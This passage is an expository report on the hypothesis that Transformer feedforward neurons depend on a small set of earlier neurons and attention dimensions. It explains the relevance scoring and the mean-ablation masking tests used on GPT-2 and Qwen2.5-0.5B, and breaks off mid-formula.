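# Sparse dependencies of feedforward neurons in Transformer language models

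## The hypothesis and the parts of a Transformer it concerns

Most large language models, including GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, are Transformers, neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A large share of a Transformer's parameters is in its feedforward blocks, each of which contains thousands of simple units called feedforward neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from its input, and every neuron in the earlier layers has added something to that input. In principle, a neuron late in the model therefore depends on tens of thousands of others.

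In July 2026, Knittel and Pfister hypothesized that the activation of each feedforward neuron depends largely on a small subset of the earlier neurons and attention outputs, and hardly at all on the rest. If so, a trained Transformer would contain a sparse graph of neurons that is not apparent from its dense weight matrices.

### The residual stream

A Transformer first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector for each one, the token embedding. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position, while Llama and Qwen handle position inside attention. In GPT-2 small, these vectors have 768 coordinates. The model then keeps a running sum at each token position, starting from these vectors, and every block adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual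 stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the blocks communicate through it.

Each layer consists of an attention block and then a feedforward block:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + Feedforward(x′)

Applying these two lines layer after layer shows that the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, sets this out. Because blocks only add to the stream, a contribution from the first layer is still in the sum at the last layer unless a later block adds its negative.

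Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention block contains several heads. At each position, a head computes a value vector, then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the current and earlier positions, giving more weight to positions that match the current position's query. In GPT-2 small, each block has 12 heads that each output 64 numbers, and these are concatenated into a vector of 768. Each number scales one column of the block's output matrix, and the sum of the scaled columns is the block's output. In this report, an attention dimension is one of these 768 numbers.

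The model normalises the stream before each block reads it. LayerNorm, used in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, used in Llama and Qwen, skips the subtraction. Normalisation is not strictly linear, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. For a given input, however, the divisor is a single number, and the other operations can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

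### Standard and gated neurons

The feedforward block works on each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 such blocks with 3,072 neurons apiece. Leaving out a constant bias term, one neuron computes

a = σ(w · LN(x))

Here x is the residual stream, LN is the normalisation, and w is the neuron's list of input weights, one per coordinate of the stream. The dot product w · LN(x) is the pre-activation, which is large when the stream points in the direction of w. The nonlinearity σ then suppresses negative values. ReLU sets them to zero, and GELU, which GPT-2 uses, is a smooth variant. The result a is the neuron's activation. The neuron adds a × u to the stream, where u is its output vector, fixed once training ends. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) describes a neuron as reading in one direction and writing in another.

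Only the number a changes from token to token. Neurons and attention dimensions can be treated the same way because each contributes a varying number times a fixed vector. Either one is a source for any later neuron whose input includes its contribution.

Current models mostly use a gated neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested feedforward blocks in which each neuron reads the stream twice and multiplies the two readings. In the most widely used variant, SwiGLU, the activation is

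a = Swish(w_gate · LN(x)) × (w_in · LN(x))

where Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, a curve close to ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The block now needs three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. The gated versions predicted text better, a success that the paper attributes to "divine benevolence". PaLM, Llama and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts.

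Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of the linear reading. The same neuron may therefore add its output vector on one token and subtract it on the next. A gated neuron also has two sets of dependencies, because a source can affect the gate, the linear reading, or both.

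### What the hypothesis claims

More precisely, the hypothesis is that a given target neuron depends mainly on a small set of sources, which is the same for every token. If those sources keep their true values and every other source is held at its average, the target's activation should barely change over ordinary text.

Each neuron has one set of sources for all tokens, whether the text is a legal contract or a Python script. The hypothesis would be easier to satisfy if the set could change with each token. It covers only direct contributions, so the inputs to those sources do not count. The set always includes the token embedding. "Small" has no fixed threshold, so the hypothesis is a matter of degree, and the useful measure is the retained share, the percentage of sources left unmasked.

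### Three properties called sparsity

Researchers use "sparse" for at least three properties of a network. Weight sparsity means most weights are exactly zero. Activation sparsity means only a small share of neurons is strongly active on a given token. Dependency sparsity, the subject of the hypothesis, means a small share of a neuron's sources largely determines its activation. Any one of these can hold without the other two, as a toy network shows. The network has four source neurons, one target neuron and a residual stream of four coordinates, with no attention or normalisation. Its 20 weights are the four numbers in each source's output vector and the target's four input weights.

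For an example of weight sparsity alone, suppose every source writes only to the first coordinate and the target reads only that coordinate, so 15 of the 20 weights are zero. Suppose also that all four sources are active on every token, with activations that vary independently between 2 and 10. The target then adds up four equally variable inputs and depends equally on all of them. The zeros do not make the target's dependencies sparse, because one shared coordinate of the stream is enough to connect two neurons.

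The example has activation sparsity alone if all 20 weights are ½ and each source independently has an activation of 10 on one token in twenty and 0 on the rest. No weight is zero, and each source still reaches the target with strength 1 (the sum of four products of ¼). Nothing is active on most tokens, but over a long text each source accounts for a quarter of the target's variation, so a list of two sources misses half of it.

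Changing only the activations can produce dependency sparsity on its own. In this example, every weight is still ½ and every source is active on every token, but the first source's activation varies between 2 and 10 while the other three stay between 4.9 and 5.1. The target's pre-activation is then always within 0.3 of the first source's activation plus 15. The first source therefore accounts for almost all of the target's variation, even though no weight is zero and no neuron is silent.

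The three properties also require different measurements. Weight sparsity can be measured by counting the zeros in a stored model. Activation sparsity has to be measured while the model runs, because it depends on the input. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) contrasts this with weight pruning, where the zeros are in place before the model runs. Dependency sparsity depends on both the weights and how the sources behave over some body of text, so measuring it on different text could in principle give a different result.

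### Why few dependencies would be surprising

A neuron in the last feedforward block of GPT-2 small comes after 11 feedforward blocks of 3,072 neurons each and 12 attention blocks of 768 dimensions each, or 43,008 sources in total. The same count for GPT-2 XL, the largest version, is 377,600. In GPT-2 small, all 43,008 sources write to a stream of 768 coordinates, which has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, so their output vectors must overlap. A neuron that reads one of these vectors will therefore pick up a little of nearly all the others.

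These small overlaps add up. Wang shows that for randomly oriented vectors, the squared cosine of the angle between them averages exactly 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates. If the 43,008 output vectors had equal lengths and random directions, and their activations varied independently and by equal amounts, the stray contributions to a target neuron would have a combined variance of 43,008/768, or 56 times that of a single source perfectly aligned with the target's input weights. A neuron tuned exactly to one source would then receive mostly noise. Training does not leave vectors in random directions, and many sources are barely active much of the time, so the calculation does not predict how a real model behaves. It does show that the architecture alone does not make dependencies sparse.

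A second reason for surprise is superposition, an idea that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed using small artificial networks. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons, using directions that are almost at right angles. One active feature then looks like slight activity in many others. The network can tolerate this interference if each feature is rare, because few are active together.

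If a language model spreads each feature over many neurons in this way, a later neuron that responds to the feature would have to gather it from all of them. Knittel and Pfister acknowledge that this would lead us to expect broad dependencies. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that trained networks may be noisily simulating much larger and sparser ones. On that view, the sparse graph connects features, and the neurons reflect it only noisily. Under the hypothesis, the neurons themselves form the sparse graph, which is a stronger claim and easier to check. Researchers still disagree about how far superposition describes large language models.

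### What a short list would be good for

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this by breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole. For a neuron, a natural first step is to find out what makes it active. A person or an automatic labelling program could inspect twenty causes one by one and ask what each responds to, but nobody can do that with this neuron's 43,008 sources. Small percentages can mislead, because keeping one per cent of those sources still leaves 430.

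Short lists would also help in the search for circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components that accounts for a particular behaviour, such as completing an addition. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extract some circuits whose nodes are attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, and others whose nodes are single neurons. GPT-2 small has about 620 million candidate connections between pairs of feedforward neurons, and a list of sources for each neuron would rule out most of them before the search begins. The lists are not themselves circuits, because they give a neuron's sources in general rather than for a particular behaviour.

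### How to test it, and what would refute it

Researchers test whether a component matters by replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input and measuring what changes. This is called ablation. Zero ablation uses zero as the replacement, and mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset.

In the toy network with one varying source, zero ablation of the three steady sources lowers the target's pre-activation by about 15, while mean ablation shifts it by at most 0.3. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls mean ablation more principled because it removes what varies across the data and keeps what is constant, whereas zero is an arbitrary point that can take a model far from its usual range. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) attributes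 the danger to the shared stream, through which setting even an irrelevant component to zero can disrupt later layers that do matter.

Knittel and Pfister use mean ablation, so a source that makes a large but constant contribution to a neuron's input counts as irrelevant, because that contribution acts like part of the neuron's bias. A short list of sources therefore explains why the neuron is more active on one token than on another, but not its average level. The single-neuron test masks a source only in the input to one target neuron and leaves it intact for all the others.

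In an ablation experiment, a set of components is sufficient if keeping only that set preserves the result, and necessary if removing it destroys the result. If two sources always carry the same signal and either one is enough, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. For this reason, the guide *how to use and interpret activation patching* warns that experiments which restore activations and experiments which corrupt them are not symmetric. The hypothesis claims only sufficiency, so finding a second list that works just as well would not refute it.

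Several findings would count against the hypothesis. If a neuron's sources contributed independently and equally, keeping a share p of them would keep a share p of the variance, and the correlation between the true and the masked pre-activation would be √p, or about 0.32 with 10% of the sources kept and 0.71 with 50%. If the best available lists did no better than this, neurons would have no favoured sources and the hypothesis would be false. It would also fail if random lists preserved activations as well as chosen ones, because the sources would then be interchangeable copies. A third failure could appear only when the lists are applied to the whole model. Each list might reproduce its own neuron closely, but the small errors could compound from layer to layer and ruin the model's predictions. The lists would then describe individual neurons but not the model's overall computation.

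## Splitting a neuron's input by source and ranking the sources

To test whether a short list of sources is enough for a neuron, researchers must measure how much each source contributes to the neuron's input and choose which sources to list. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) split the neuron's pre-activation into one term per source, then rank the sources by how much each term varies over a sample of text. Neither step requires training a second model.

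### The pre-activation as a sum

Just before a feedforward block, the residual stream at one token position is

x = Σ c_s u_s

where the sum runs over everything that has written to the stream so far. For a neuron or an attention dimension, u_s is the output vector and c_s is the activation. The sum also includes the token embedding, the position embedding in GPT-2, and the bias vectors of earlier blocks. Nothing scales these up or down, so their c_s is always 1.

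The neuron's input is x after LayerNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that only LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation has to happen while the model runs. The other steps can be merged beforehand into the vectors and weights on either side.

Subtracting the mean is linear, so centring each term of a sum centres the sum. Knittel and Pfister therefore subtract from every output vector the mean of its coordinates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows how to merge the scale and the shift into the neuron's weights and bias. The scale multiplies the input weights coordinate by coordinate, and the dot product of the shift with the original weights is added to the bias. From here on, u_s is a centred output vector, and w and b are the merged weights and bias.

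That leaves the division. If Z is the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates, the pre-activation is

z = Σ c_s (w · u_s) / Z + b

The dot product w · u_s is the alignment between a source and the target neuron. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. A source's contribution is its activation times its alignment, divided by Z.

In a small example, a stream with four coordinates is the sum of a token embedding and the outputs of two sources, P and Q. The centred vectors are (1, 1, −1, −1) for the embedding, (1, −1, 1, −1) for P and (1, −1, −1, 1) for Q. If P and Q both have an activation of 2, the stream is (5, −3, −1, −1) and Z is 3. A neuron with input weights (2, 0, 1, 0) and no bias has alignments of 1, 3 and 1 with the three vectors. Its pre-activation is therefore 1/3 + 6/3 + 2/3 = 3, which equals the result of applying the weights to the whole normalised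 stream.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) had already derived this way of splitting a normalised sum, under the name "distributive law", and used it to divide the output of an attention block among the input tokens. Knittel and Pfister use it to divide the input of a single neuron among individual neurons and attention dimensions.

### What stays fixed when a source changes

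For any one token, the equation is exact, since it only rearranges arithmetic that the model already performs. It is less reliable for predicting what would happen if a source had a different activation, because Z depends on all the sources.

Suppose source Q in the example outputs zero. If Z stays at 3, the pre-activation drops from 3 to 2.33. But if we recompute Z, it falls to 2.24, which enlarges the other contributions and raises the pre-activation to 3.13. Losing Q's positive contribution therefore makes the neuron more active.

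Baroni and colleagues measured the effect of fixing the divisor at the output of GPT-2 small. For each attention head, they calculated how much removing the head's output from the final residual stream changes the model's score for the correct next token, once with the divisor fixed and once with it recomputed. The two results differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). This shows that fixing the divisor can cause substantial errors, but the figure does not carry over directly to a feedforward neuron's sources because it concerns whole heads and the model's last normalisation.

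In their masking test, Knittel and Pfister take Z from the unmodified run of the model. This isolates the direct contributions, which the hypothesis concerns. Masked sources still affect the target through Z, because the true divisor depends on all of them. The neuron therefore needs the sources on a short list plus one number that summarises the size of the whole stream.

Some evidence suggests that models need little of the information in this number. Baroni and colleagues replaced the divisor with a constant in every normalisation layer of all four GPT-2 models, one layer at a time, while fine-tuning the models. The final prediction loss on a filtered text collection was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. However, the models had to adapt to the change, and removing all the normalisation layers at once broke them irreparably. GPT-2 can therefore learn to do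 without a varying Z, but the neurons of the original model may still use it.

The equation also takes the attention activations as given, although earlier neurons influence both the values each head averages and the weights it gives them. If an earlier neuron changes where a head attends, or if a head copies that neuron's output from another position, the effect is counted under an attention dimension and not under the neuron. The choice of attention dimensions is partly arbitrary. Rotating a head's value vectors and undoing the rotation in its output matrix leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but gives 64 different dimensions, which could rank differently.

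### RMSNorm, rotary embeddings and gated neurons

Knittel and Pfister developed the method for GPT-2 and adapted it to Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers of 4,864 neurons each. Two of the adaptations are simple. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so the output vectors need no centring, and Z becomes the root mean square of the coordinates. Rotary position embeddings act inside the attention blocks, so no position vector enters the residual stream, and information about position reaches a neuron through the attention dimensions.

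Gated neurons need more care. When a gated neuron is a source, its activation c_s is the product of the gate and the linear reading, because this product is what scales its output vector. When it is the target, each branch has its own input weights and therefore its own set of alignments:

z_gate = Σ c_s (w_gate · u_s) / Z

z_in = Σ c_s (w_in · u_s) / Z

The neuron's activation is Swish(z_gate) × z_in. Multiplying two sums produces terms that involve pairs of sources, so the whole activation cannot be written as one contribution per source. The two branches, z_gate and z_in, can only be split separately.

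In their single-neuron tests, Knittel and Pfister examine only the gate, which they treat as the counterpart of an ordinary GELU neuron. When they mask the whole model, they mask the inputs to both branches. The single-neuron results for Qwen therefore cover only one of each neuron's two branches. A source that matters only for the linear branch, and so for the sign of the neuron's output, would not show up in these results.

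### The relevance score

With a term for each source, the next step is to rank them. Under mean ablation, the target loses each masked source's deviation from its average. The average squared deviation is the variance, and Knittel and Pfister use the variance of the contribution as the relevance score. Since the alignment is constant for a given pair, it comes out of the variance as a square:

R = Var((c/Z)(w · u)) = (w · u)² × Var(c/Z)

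The score uses c/Z rather than c because the neuron receives the stream after normalisation, so an activation of 10 contributes less to the neuron's input on a token where the stream is large. The difference between c/Z and c is not trivial, since Baroni and colleagues report that in GPT-2 the stream consistently has a larger spread at the first token of a text and at end-of-text markers.

The score and the masking test do not match perfectly. The test replaces c with its average and keeps the true Z, so masking a source with a constant activation changes nothing. Such a source still scores slightly above zero, because c/Z varies whenever Z does. This doesn't matter for the embeddings, which stay unmasked whatever their rank.

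The factorised score is useful because it takes little computation. GPT-2 small has about 807 million pairs of a source and a target neuron, and masking each source for each target would mean evaluating every pair over many tokens. The factorised score needs only one variance for each of the 43,008 sources, measured by running the model over sample text. The alignments come from multiplying weight matrices, and each score then takes a single multiplication. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) uses the same kind of shortcut to score more than 300 million connections in one pass over its text.

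An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, had already used a score of this form for pruning, which means deleting parts of a model so that it takes less computation to run. They multiply the variance of each input to a layer by the sum of its squared weights to all the outputs, and they replace deleted inputs with their averages. Their score is the score above summed over the layer's outputs, so it measures how much an input matters to the whole layer. With half of LLaMA-7B pruned, their method reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 31.8, compared with 366 for another pruning method and 12.6 for the full model. Replacing inputs with their averages may account for much of the improvement over the other method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score.

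### A worked example

Suppose a target neuron has five sources with the following alignments and standard deviations of c/Z.

| Source | Alignment | Standard deviation | Relevance score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 11% |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 68% |
| C | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 11% |
| D | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 11% |
| E | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.03% |

B accounts for about two thirds of the summed variance because its alignment and the variability of its activation are both high enough, although neither is the highest. Ranking by alignment alone would put A first even though its activation hardly varies, and ranking by variability alone would put D first even though it is barely aligned with the target. C lowers the pre-activation when it is more active than usual, but because the alignment is squared, C gets the same score as a source that raises the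 pre-activation by the same amount.

If the five sources vary independently, the pre-activation computed from B alone has a correlation of 0.82 with the full pre-activation. The correlation is 0.33 for A alone or D alone.

### Sources that cancel out

The score, like the example, relies on the parts being independent. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. The score leaves out the covariances, which are all zero only when the parts are uncorrelated.

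If two contributions each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.95, their variations nearly cancel, and their sum has a variance of only 1 + 1 − 1.9 = 0.1. Both still receive a high score. If the list has room for both, they take up two places but together explain very little. If the cut-off falls between them, masking only one causes an average squared error of 1, ten times the error of 0.1 from masking both.

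Ranking by variance can also lead to the opposite mistake, underrating contributions that vary together. A hundred contributions with a variance of 0.01 each would rank far below a single contribution with a variance of 1, but if the hundred are perfectly correlated, their sum has a variance of 100.

Turner and colleagues found two nearly cancelling inputs to a learned feature in a one-layer Transformer. The feature was a unit from a second model trained to imitate the feedforward block. It received information about token position along a direct path and through attention. These two inputs moved in opposite directions, with a slope of −0.993 and a correlation of about −0.95, so their sum was roughly constant. The feature responds to newlines in blocks of code, but someone who looked only at the largest weights into it would have concluded that it depends on position.

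Cancellation can also arise because later components remove what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced the output of one attention head in the first layer of a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of that output. Blocking the direct path from the first head to these six stopped most of the removal. The writing head's contribution to the model's choice between its top two predictions had a correlation of −0.70 with the erasing heads' contribution. Any feedforward neuron after the third attention block that reads this direction receives both the original signal and its negative.

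Individual neurons can do this too. Gerstner and Schütze describe "depletion" neurons, which weaken the direction they detect. In the 12 models they examined, neurons that strengthen the direction they detect dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards depletion. A later neuron that reads the depleted direction would receive opposing contributions from the depletion neuron and from whatever wrote the direction.

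How common this is probably depends on the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, adjacent layers added partly opposing vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 showed no such pattern.

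A negative cosine is a problem for the relevance score only if the opposition between layers varies with the token, because mean ablation leaves constant opposition in place. When Patrawala and colleagues paired one layer's output on one token with the next layer's output on a different token in Llama 3.1 8B, the average similarity was close to zero. The opposition therefore varies with the token and produces negative covariance. When they scaled one layer's output up or down, the next layer's correction grew or shrank roughly in proportion. These results don't measure covariance between a neuron's individual sources, but they do suggest that the score is more reliable in GPT-2 than in Qwen.

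A poor ranking can make neurons seem to need more sources than they do, but it cannot make a bad list look good, because the masking test measures the result of keeping the listed sources. Knittel and Pfister therefore treat their list sizes as upper bounds and note that a better ranking measure might find shorter lists.

One candidate score is the covariance between a source's contribution and the target's whole pre-activation. These covariances add up to the true variance of the pre-activation, and the cancelling pair above would score only 0.05 each. The calculation would still be manageable, needing one vector of 768 numbers per source in GPT-2 small instead of a single variance. Knittel and Pfister do not test this kind of score.

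### One ranking for every text

The score also averages over all kinds of text. Suppose one source contributes 10 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, so its variance is about 0.1. Another source's contribution varies on every token with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its variance is 0.25. The second source ranks higher, even though the first has twenty times as much influence on the tokens where it appears.

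This follows from the hypothesis, which assigns each neuron one list of sources for all tokens. A neuron that responds to French in one setting and to code in another may need a long list to cover both, even if it uses few sources on any given token. Gradient-based methods such as RelP avoid this problem by scoring components separately for each prompt, but they do not produce a single list that applies to all prompts.

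### How the scoring rules compare

Knittel and Pfister compared their score with alignment alone, activity alone (the variance of c/Z) and random choice. For each rule, they kept the top-ranked sources of every neuron in the middle layer of each model and held the other sources at their averages. They then checked whether the masked pre-activation still distinguished the tokens on which the neuron was active, meaning that its true activation was above 0.5.

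Their measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen active token has a higher masked pre-activation than a randomly chosen inactive one. A value of 1 means the masked pre-activations separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if a neuron is active on two tokens out of five, there are six pairs of an active and an inactive token. If the active token has the higher masked pre-activation in five of those pairs, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

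AUROC depends only on the order of the masked values, so doubling them all or adding a constant leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC can be misleading when a neuron is rarely active. If a neuron is active on 100 tokens out of 10,000, an AUROC of 0.9 means the average active token still ranks below 990 inactive ones. For normally distributed pre-activations and a neuron that is active on 5% of tokens, an AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.7.

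By this measure, alignment alone did nearly as well as the full score in GPT-2 small, large and XL. In GPT-2 medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, adding the activity statistics visibly improved the selection, especially for short lists. Activity alone did markedly worse than the full score in every model. Knittel and Pfister suggest that the models differ in how evenly their sources vary. If all sources fluctuate by similar amounts, the variance term is nearly constant and alignment determines the order.

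The same reasoning may explain why Turner and colleagues found weight size to be a poor guide. In their one-layer model, the largest weight from the token "IN" to any output was for "utions", which never follows it in the training text. When they removed connections, ranking by a measure that included activity and the effect on the output preserved predictions far better than ranking by weight size. Many of their sources were tokens, and some tokens are vastly more common than others, so including activity makes more difference to the ranking than it would for sources with similar activity.

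In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) identified one or two neurons in each of four models that carried much of the answer in a true-or-false task, changed the activations of those neurons, and measured how strongly later components responded. The alignment between the neurons' output vectors and the later components' input weights predicted the strength of the response, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. This result cannot show whether alignment alone is enough to rank many sources for one target or whether activity matters too, because the experiment compared many targets of the same few sources, and a source's activity is the same for all its targets.

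Keeping a random 25% of the sources gave an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.86 across the models. Scores well above 0.5 are expected, because even an arbitrary quarter of the input should preserve some of the signal. If the contributions were independent, equal and normally distributed, a random quarter would have a correlation of 0.5 with the full input, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.8 for a neuron active on 5% of tokens. The random lists therefore did about as well as they would if every source carried its own small share of the signal. If the sources had been copies of one another, a random quarter would have preserved the neuron's activity almost perfectly.

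## Keeping only the top-ranked sources of a single neuron

Once a neuron's sources are ranked by relevance, the hypothesis can be tested by measuring how many of them are needed to approximate the neuron's pre-activation. For every feedforward neuron in five models, Knittel and Pfister kept the top-ranked sources, held the rest at their averages, and compared the resulting pre-activation with the true one.

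### The masking test

The model first runs on a text without any changes, which gives each source's activation and the divisor Z at every token. For a target neuron and a list of K sources, the masked pre-activation is

z_masked = (Σ_kept c_s (w · u_s) + Σ_masked c̄_s (w · u_s)) / Z + b

where c̄_s is the average activation of source s over a sample of text. The token embedding is always among the kept terms, as is the position embedding in GPT-2, and neither counts towards K.

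Suppose that on some token Z is 2, b is −0.5 and the embedding adds 1 to the sum. The neuron has three sources.

| Source | Activation | Average activation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1.2 | −1 |

The true pre-activation is (1 + 6 + 0.1 − 1)/2 − 0.5 = 2.55. Keeping only A gives (1 + 6 + 0.2 − 1.2)/2 − 0.5 = 2.5, which is almost the same. Keeping only B gives 0.45.

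All of this is arithmetic on recorded numbers, and the masked value never goes back into the model.

### Models, text and measures

The five models are the four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 490 million. Knittel and Pfister computed the averages and variances from part of the training documents in MiniPile, a text collection, and ran the masking tests on part of its test documents.

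Kaddour (2023), in *The MiniPile Challenge for Data-Efficient Language Models*, built MiniPile from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte mixture of web pages, books, dialogue, scientific writing and code. He sorted the documents into 220 clusters, looked at ten examples from each, and discarded 38 clusters, which contained near-duplicates, pornography, navigation bars, product specifications and long lists of names. MiniPile has a million training documents and 10,000 test documents.

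Using separate documents guards against averages that fit the sample text by chance, though this risk was small because the method estimates only one average and one variance per source. Both halves come from one collection, so the split does not show whether the same lists would work on a different kind of text.

Knittel and Pfister used two measures. The first is the Pearson correlation between a neuron's true and masked pre-activations across tokens, averaged over the neurons in a layer. At a correlation of 0.9, the masked value accounts for 81% of the variance of the true one. The second is the AUROC, again counting a neuron as active when its activation exceeds 0.5, which for GELU requires a pre-activation above about 0.67.

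Because active tokens are rare, precision is a useful check on the AUROC. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends precision when one class far outnumbers the other. Here, precision would be the share of tokens flagged as active that really are. Suppose a neuron has normally distributed pre-activations, is active on 5% of tokens, and has an AUROC of 0.9. If we flag the 5% of tokens with the highest masked pre-activations, only about 40% of the flagged tokens will be active.

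Both measures also fail to detect when a masked pre-activation varies too little. If contributions are independent, keeping sources that account for half of the variance gives a masked pre-activation with only 0.71 times the true standard deviation. Suppose the true pre-activation has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so that it exceeds 0.67 on about 5% of tokens. The masked one exceeds 0.67 on about 1%, so the neuron would be inactive on most of the tokens where it should be active. Rescaling the masked values to correct this would change neither the correlation nor the AUROC. The error matters once later layers receive the masked activations.

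### How closely the masked values followed the true ones

Keeping 10% or more of the sources gave strong correlations and high AUROC scores in all five models. With 5% kept, most layers still had an AUROC above 0.9.

Results varied more from layer to layer in Qwen2.5-0.5B than in GPT-2, and Qwen's middle layers did notably worse than its early and late ones. This may be because adjacent layers in the Qwen2 family add partly opposing vectors, as Patrawala and colleagues found, and ranking by variance handles opposing contributions badly. Nobody has tested this explanation. The Qwen results also cover only each neuron's gate.

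In the first layer, by contrast, the masked pre-activations got only slightly worse even when Knittel and Pfister kept just 1% of the sources. A first-layer neuron's only sources are the dimensions of the first attention block. GPT-2 small has 768 of these, so 1% is about eight. Knittel and Pfister conclude that the token and position embeddings dominate these neurons. Since the test never masks the embeddings, the result is little evidence for sparse dependencies between neurons.

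Knittel and Pfister generally describe a neuron's sources as coming from preceding layers, but the attention block in the neuron's own layer must also count, because otherwise a first-layer neuron would have no sources.

The scores are averages over all the neurons in a layer, so they could hide large differences between neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared replications of GPT-2 trained from five different random starting points. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models that was active on the same text. These "universal" neurons usually had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular word. Their pre-activations were usually negative and occasionally very high, while those of other neurons were close to normally distributed.

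In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed the threshold for universality. These are the neurons that researchers can most easily interpret. Masking might work badly for them or it might work best for them, but a layer's average would barely change either way. Knittel and Pfister report only layer averages, without the breakdown by type of neuron that would settle this.

### From percentages to counts

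A neuron in layer ℓ of GPT-2 small has (ℓ − 1) × 3,072 + ℓ × 768 sources. Calculated the same way, a neuron in the last layer of each model has the following number of sources.

| Model | Width of the stream | Sources | 10% of sources | 5% of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 43,008 | 4,301 | 2,150 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 118,784 | 11,878 | 5,939 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 225,280 | 22,528 | 11,264 |
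| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 377,600 | 37,760 | 18,880 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 133,376 | 13,338 | 6,669 |

Even the 5% list for the smallest model is far too long for a person to inspect source by source.

In GPT-2 small, the 10% list also has 4,301 sources, more than five times the residual stream's 768 coordinates. Those coordinates determine the neuron's pre-activation exactly, so the list is not a more compact description of the neuron's input. The same is true of 10% lists from the model's third layer onwards, which all have more than 768 entries. But the list shows where the input came from, because each entry is one neuron or one attention dimension, while each coordinate of the stream mixes contributions from every source.

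The test is not trivial despite the length of the list, because it has no adjustable coefficients and the kept sources have the activations that the model gave them. With 4,301 adjustable coefficients, one could reproduce almost any vector of 768 numbers.

The same percentage also covers more sources in a larger model. Five per cent is 2,150 sources in GPT-2 small and 18,880 in GPT-2 XL. If neurons needed roughly the same number of sources regardless of model size, the percentage they needed would shrink as models grew. Knittel and Pfister compare the models at equal percentages, but comparing them at equal numbers of sources would show whether the needed percentage shrinks.

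### What selection alone would achieve

Keeping the top-ranked sources works better than keeping random ones even in a network with no sparse structure, because some sources will align with a neuron's input weights better than others by chance, and the ranking selects them. To judge the results, we therefore need a baseline for how well the top-ranked sources would do by chance. Knittel and Pfister do not provide one, and the figures below come from a separate calculation.

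If the sources contribute independently, vary equally, and have alignments with the target neuron that are normally distributed around zero, then the variance of each contribution is proportional to the square of its alignment. A source with twice the alignment contributes four times the variance, so even under these assumptions the variance is spread unevenly across sources.

Suppose we keep a share p of the sources. Let t be the cut-off that the size of a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, and let φ(t) be the height of the normal curve there. The kept sources hold a share of the variance equal to

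p + 2tφ(t)

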